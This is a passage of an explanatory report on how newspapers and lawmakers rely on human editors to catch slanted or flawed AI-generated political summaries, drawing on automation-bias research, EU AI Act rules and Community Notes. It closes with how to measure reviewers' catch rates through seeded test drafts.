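The audit doesn't show how often ordinary voters encounter such sources, because NewsGuard built its prompts around the partisan sites. An answer can take an accurate fact from a partisan site, so not all 81 were necessarily misleading. ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, smaller differences between chatbots could easily be chance. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

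A month later, the American broadcaster NPR published *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report on sites of unknown origin that were targeting important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. This suggests that developers can deal with some of the problem before a reader has to.

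A larger test indicates that fact-checking alone would miss many flawed answers. The evaluation company Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from four leading chatbots on politics and other subjects. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of the answers about the midterm elections had a material flaw, such as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). If both figures describe the same answers, about 54% were flawed without containing a factual error, and a reader who caught every factual error but checked nothing else would accept six in ten of the flawed answers. But the 90% depends heavily on what the experts counted as a lean or a bad source, and a more lenient standard would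 give a much lower figure.

People who avoid chatbots are not necessarily less likely to encounter false information. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard, the chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if, for example, it repeated a false story as true. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page of results gave false information. The comparison is rough because a person who sees ten links can at least compare them.

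### When EU law accepts human review

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including politics. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule does not cover a chatbot's news summary for one user, because the summary is not published.

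In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that human review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text, and that the review must at least include fact-checking. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have another AI system check the text, or get quick approval from an editor who hasn't engaged with it. A publisher loses the exemption if it lets an AI system make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

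VG's second model therefore doesn't count as human review, but checks by VG's journalists could. In one of the Commission's examples, which is very close to what Bergens Tidende does, an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision needs a label unless it has been through review or editorial control.

An editor could meet this standard and still approve the housing summary. Every sentence is true, so a fact-check would find nothing wrong. In its definitions, the Commission mentions accurate information and trustworthy sources but not balance. Examining "the substance" could include asking what the text leaves out, and a good editor would ask, but the minimum requirement is better suited to catching misleading text than slanted text.

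It may also be hard to tell afterwards whether an editor engaged with a text. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible AI officer at Czech Television, took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content. She told the Reuters Institute that she doubts how well the exemption will work, because it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets". Even a log showing that the editor opened every source wouldn't prove engagement, because people can open a source without taking it in, as some students did in the life-support experiment. The Commission does not accept an editorial policy on paper as proof of review, but it lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. A newspaper with an established procedure may therefore face few questions about what its editors do in the minute they spend on each summary.

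Article 50(4) is a labelling rule, which a publisher breaks by omitting a required label. A newspaper still complies if its editor properly examines a slanted summary but misses the slant. This is reasonable for a transparency law, but it means that compliance does not show that editors catch most slanted text.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act draws directly on the psychological research. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. This tendency, called automation bias, is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

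The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of labour. It argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be difficult to enforce. In a newsroom, for example, a software company can warn about automation bias in its manual, but the newspaper decides how much time an editor has to review each draft.

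Awareness is also a fairly weak remedy. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

A newspaper's summarising tool would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a newspaper's tool for summarising a budget debate is not intended to do that.

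The duty does not yet apply, even to the uses on the list. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date, and a date in 2028 for some other high-risk systems. The amendment did not postpone the labelling rule in Article 50(4).

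Article 14 is also the only part of the Act that requires a specific number of reviewers. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm the match separately. Requiring separate confirmation prevents the second person from just countersigning the first one's decision, but both can still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

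### Whether a weak check can do harm

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, yet the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms. Green argues that this gives officials a false sense of security and lets both them and their suppliers avoid answering for the harm the algorithms cause.

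Whether a weak check is worse than none depends on what the newspaper would have done without it. Suppose that reporters who write 1,000 summaries by hand produce 20 slanted ones, while a model produces 100, of which editors catch 60. With the model and the editors, the newspaper publishes 40. If it would have used the model anyway, review has kept 60 slanted summaries from readers. But if it adopted the model only because its managers trusted the editors to catch the slant, the promise of review has doubled the number published, from 20 to 40. These figures are invented, and a good model might well produce fewer slanted summaries than reporters do. But the example shows that Green's argument can hold even when reviewers catch most of the faults.

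Human review seems to give the public only limited reassurance. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* describes a six-country survey in which only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check what generative AI produces. If review creates a false sense of security in journalism, that effect is probably stronger among the editors and lawmakers who rely on the check than among the public.

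The usual reply to Green is that human review makes somebody responsible as well as catching errors. A reader who objects to the housing summary can complain to an editor, who has to answer for approving it, whereas nobody can hold a model to account. An editor who expects such complaints also has a reason to read carefully.

However, responsibility can fall on the wrong person. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the test car's operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Yet Uber's decisions had made her distraction more likely. An editor with 200 drafts to approve could likewise take the blame for a workload someone else chose. The EU's labelling rule mostly avoids this, because the Commission treats the company as the user of the AI system and does not treat journalists working under the company's instructions as separate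 users with their own duties.

Responsibility also doesn't require review, since a newspaper could publish unreviewed summaries with a label and still accept responsibility for them. The reply to Green is therefore a good argument for naming someone who must answer for a text, but it gives no reason to believe that a reviewer would have noticed a missing argument.

Naming someone does make it easier to complain. Publishers who rely on the exemption must make the identity and contact details of whoever has editorial responsibility easy to find. The opposition's press office will probably notice at once that the housing summary omits its argument, and will know whom to call. A complaint comes too late for the first readers, but it may be the only way the newspaper learns of the omission.

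Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work, before the public approves or rejects the plan. A newspaper doesn't need public approval to use a language model, and shouldn't, because such a requirement would threaten press freedom. But it could still gather similar evidence by measuring how many slanted summaries its editors catch before it tells readers that a person checks every one.

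## How to raise the catch rate and how to measure it

Psychologists have mostly tested ways of getting people to check a machine's output. Newspapers also need ways to help editors notice what it leaves out, and there is much less evidence for those.

### Practice with a machine that fails

People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system described earlier, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

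In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had already seen it miss faults. By the second missed fault, the gap had almost disappeared, presumably because the first group had now also learned from experience that the aid could miss faults.

However, the training helped only against the kind of failure students had seen. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whether or not they had seen it miss faults. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students saw wrong diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

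An editor who has practised on drafts with invented figures will therefore probably learn to check figures. To teach editors to look for missing arguments, a trainer could let them approve a draft like the housing summary and then show them the opposition's speech. This would take only an afternoon and a few prepared drafts. But each group had only about a dozen students, and the test came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last in a newsroom.

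### Answering for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students with an automated aid made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but they may just have been more careful people.

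Perhaps the pilots had little room to improve because they already took their responsibility seriously. The same may be true of an editor who is publicly named as responsible for what the newspaper prints.

What editors are held accountable for also matters. A newspaper that counts how many drafts each editor approves in an hour, but hears about slant only when a party complains, is holding its editors accountable for speed. To hold them accountable for accuracy, it needs a way to measure accuracy.

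### Deciding before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer, for example by hiding the answer until they have given their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several such designs on 199 online workers, who tried to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in pictured meals. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

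When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the cognitive forcing group did so 27% of the time, and people without any AI did so 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, so the forcing group must have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

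The benefit can also disappear once people see the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain the witness testimony from three criminal cases and asked how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. 66% of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

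The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change it. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not reliably better than the 34% for people who responded to the AI before judging for themselves. Most of those who answered wrongly chose a "medium" probability of guilt, as if compromising between the witnesses and the AI. Judging first also made people less accurate in the two cases where the AI was right. On their own, 35% got both right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

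An editor who judges first would read the record of the housing debate and write down each side's main argument before opening the draft. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest keeping this list on the screen next to the draft and requiring the editor to give a reason for leaving out anything on it.

Weaker kinds of forcing have performed poorly. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for pieces of writing and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some people first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but none of the groups did significantly better than people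 given no exercise. The "what if" group accepted the most faulty drafts, yet people considered that exercise more helpful, so editors' opinions of a review tool are poor evidence that it works.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The review *Who Does What?* mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Reading the record first still seems worth trying, because it gives the editor information that a pop-up question doesn't, although the reading takes time.

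### Explanations and links

Asking the model to explain its choices is tempting because it takes the editor almost no effort. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which 308 people saw a model's answers to difficult factual questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
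|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. They might help someone who has a good model and wants to be right on average, but an editor's job is to catch the model's errors. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

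According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Linking each sentence of the housing summary to the matching passage in the record would make the draft's claims easier to check. The links wouldn't help reviewers notice the missing argument, because the summary has no sentence about it to link.

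The links should therefore start from the record. The software could list every speaker's main argument with a link to the speech, and mark the arguments that the draft leaves out. This resembles a proposal called Evaluative AI, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as giving people the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. But a model would probably write the list, and if it left the opposition's argument out of the draft, it might leave it out of the list too.

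### Time

Time pressure makes people rely more on automated systems. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and they gave it more weight when they had to hurry. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time. Pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

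A newspaper that can't add review hours can divide the ones it has differently. Suppose an editor has four hours for 40 drafts. An even split gives each draft six minutes, which is too little time to read the record behind any of them. If ten of the drafts concern disputed policies, the editor could spend 15 minutes on each of those and three minutes on each of the other 30. The risk is that whoever sorts the drafts won't recognise that a policy is disputed, and that draft will get only three minutes.

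### Tools for political text

A checklist is the simplest tool made for slant. For a debate summary, it could ask who took part, what main reason each side gave, whether the draft includes it, and whether the draft attributes both sides' claims in the same way. Boxes to tick would probably achieve little, since people often fill in checklists without doing the checks, and the word "Verify" on the screen made no detectable difference to Skitka's crews. A blank line after "The opposition's main argument was" is better, because the editor of the housing summary can't complete it from the draft. (An editor in a hurry could ask a chatbot to complete it.)

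A newspaper can also check for unequal treatment by swapping the parties' names throughout the record of the housing debate, having the model summarise both versions, and comparing the summaries. As with the prompts about the Blue and Red Parties, a single pair is weak evidence, so this method is more useful to an auditor with a hundred pairs than to an editor with one.

Swapping can also miss a bias towards whoever governs. If the model leaves out the opposition's argument in 30% of its summaries, whichever party is in opposition, the two sets of summaries will look equally good and the newspaper will wrongly conclude that the model is fair. Some swaps also produce a strange debate. If a party that has always defended housing subsidies suddenly wants to cut them, a good summary might well explain its reasons at greater length.

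Automated bias detectors are fast, but most of their flags may be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are slanted, and that a detector flags 70% of them along with 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 35 slanted drafts and 95 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags will be false alarms. The 870 drafts without a flag will include 15 slanted ones, which the editor is now less likely to check. A detector trained on sentences that people labelled for biased wording will also be little help in finding omissions. If a newspaper uses a detector, it should probably show editors the flags only after they have made their own decision, so that they don't take a missing flag as a sign that a draft is sound.

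### Reviewers who disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest experiment in requiring people of different politics to agree before something is published. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pilot version showed whichever note got the most "helpful" ratings, and people tended to approve notes by their own side. X then adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which places raters on a spectrum based on their past ratings and publishes a note only if enough people with opposing viewpoints find it helpful.

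Few notes pass this test. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that only 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached agreement. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Other studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review give averages of 15 and 24 hours, but by 15 hours a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

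Political notes are particularly hard to get published. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared in public. They also cite simulations in which a small fraction of biased raters could block helpful notes.

The same review describes a study in which volunteers with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others did, and their flags were about as good. This suggests that a newspaper should welcome partisans' help in finding possible slant, but shouldn't let them veto each other's objections.

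*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that when raters can't agree about a note, it keeps the status "Needs More Ratings" and only contributors see it. Readers see the post without the note. A newspaper that held back a draft only when editors from both sides objected would likewise publish most of the disputed drafts. It would do better to let either editor stop a draft and have a third person decide from the record, which takes minutes rather than days.

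The partisan reviewer described earlier catches 69% of drafts slanted against their own party and 50% of those slanted in its favour. Suppose two such reviewers work independently and either can stop a draft.

| Pair of editors | Slant against party A caught | Slant against party B caught |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour party A | 90% | 75% |
| One favours each party | 85% | 85% |

If slant is equally common in both directions, the mixed pair catches only about two percentage points more overall. Its main advantage is that what gets through doesn't lean towards either party. If both editors had to object, the mixed pair would catch only 35%.

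Most newspapers would be reluctant to ask editors how they vote, and in some countries asking could be illegal. They could instead assign roles, so that one editor reads the housing summary as the government's press officer would and another reads it as the opposition's would. But role-play may not give an editor the knowledge a real partisan has.

### Seeded tests

None of these remedies has a known catch rate for slanted drafts, so a newspaper that adopts one has to measure the result itself. Airports do this well with threat image projection software, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Screeners learn afterward that the picture was a test, whether they spotted it or missed it. The airport can measure the hit rate during normal work, and screeners get regular practice at finding things they would otherwise hardly ever see.

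A newspaper can do the same by mixing slanted drafts into its editors' queue. The software has to stop a seeded draft from being published if an editor approves it. Editors should know that the newspaper runs such tests but not which drafts are seeds. The seeds should be rare, because people catch more faults when faults are common. If editors review 40 political drafts a day and one is a seed, collecting 100 results will take 100 working days.

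The newspaper has to decide what counts as slanted before the test. Otherwise, an editor who missed a seeded draft can reply that it was fair, and may be right. The newspaper could start with a written rule, for instance that a summary of a debate must give each side's main reason and attribute both sides' claims in the same way. People with different political views could then check each candidate draft against the record and label it separately before comparing answers.

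The labelers don't have to be perfect judges. Suppose that five people each label a draft correctly 81% of the time, roughly as often as BABE's trained students did by the earlier estimate, and that their mistakes are independent. If the newspaper keeps only the drafts on which at least four agree, it will keep about 76% of them, and fewer than 1% of those will have the wrong label. This method would not remove mistakes that all five share, which is the reason for choosing people who disagree about politics.

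Throwing out the disputed drafts makes the test easier than reviewers' actual work, because the remaining slant is easy to recognise. The newspaper should therefore report how many drafts it threw out and treat the catch rate as applying only to clear cases.

### What 62 out of 100 means

Suppose the editors catch 62 of 100 seeds. If *h* is the share caught and *n* is the number of seeds, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

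[*h* + 1.96²/(2*n*) ± 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + 1.96²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + 1.96²/*n*)

which runs from about 52% to 71%. The newspaper can be fairly confident that its editors miss more than a quarter of drafts like these, but it can't tell whether they miss three in ten or nearly half.

That is precise enough to show a problem, but often not to show that a remedy worked. If the editors go on a course and then catch 72 of the next 100, the improvement could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 62% to 72%, the newspaper would need about 340 seeds before the course and 340 after it. Results for one person are even less precise. An editor who catches six seeds out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so bonuses should not depend on such a result.

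The 62% catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, which the newspaper can measure by adding 100 drafts that the same judges agreed were sound. If editors flag eight of these, their *d′* is about 1.7. If they flag 40, it is about 0.6, and they are poor at telling slanted drafts from sound ones despite the same catch rate. The newspaper can't estimate the false alarm rate from flags on ordinary drafts, because some of those drafts really are slanted.

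An overall catch rate can also hide a bias among the editors. Suppose half of the seeds are slanted against the government and half against the opposition, and the editors catch 41 from the first half and 21 from the second, for the same total of 62. The catch rates are then 82% and 42%, with intervals of roughly 69% to 90% and 29% to 56%. For a fair comparison, the seeds must be equally hard to spot in both directions. One way to achieve this is to make two versions of the same sound summary, one without the government's reason and one without the opposition's, and give each editor one version at random.

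The most likely way to get a flattering result is to use seeds that are too obvious. Adding "whined" to a draft takes seconds, whereas a convincing omission takes some care, so whoever prepares the seeds may produce too many with loaded wording. If the editors caught 75% of those drafts and 10% of drafts with a missing argument, the surplus of loaded wording would inflate the overall catch rate.

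| | Caught | Share of seeds | Share of real slanted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | 75% | 80% | 20% |
| Missing argument | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Overall catch rate | | 62% | 23% |

The editors caught 62% of the instances of bias planted in the test because four-fifths of them were easy to spot. In the newspaper's real drafts, only one-fifth are easy to spot, so the same editors would catch 23%.

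To find the real proportions of each kind of slant, somebody has to take a random sample of the model's drafts, before any editor has touched them, and compare each one with the record. At 15 minutes a draft, a sample of 200 would take 50 hours. If 5% of drafts are slanted, the sample would include only about ten of them, so the newspaper would have to keep sampling for months to estimate the proportions well. Until then, it should publish the catch rate for each kind of slant separately and leave out the overall figure.
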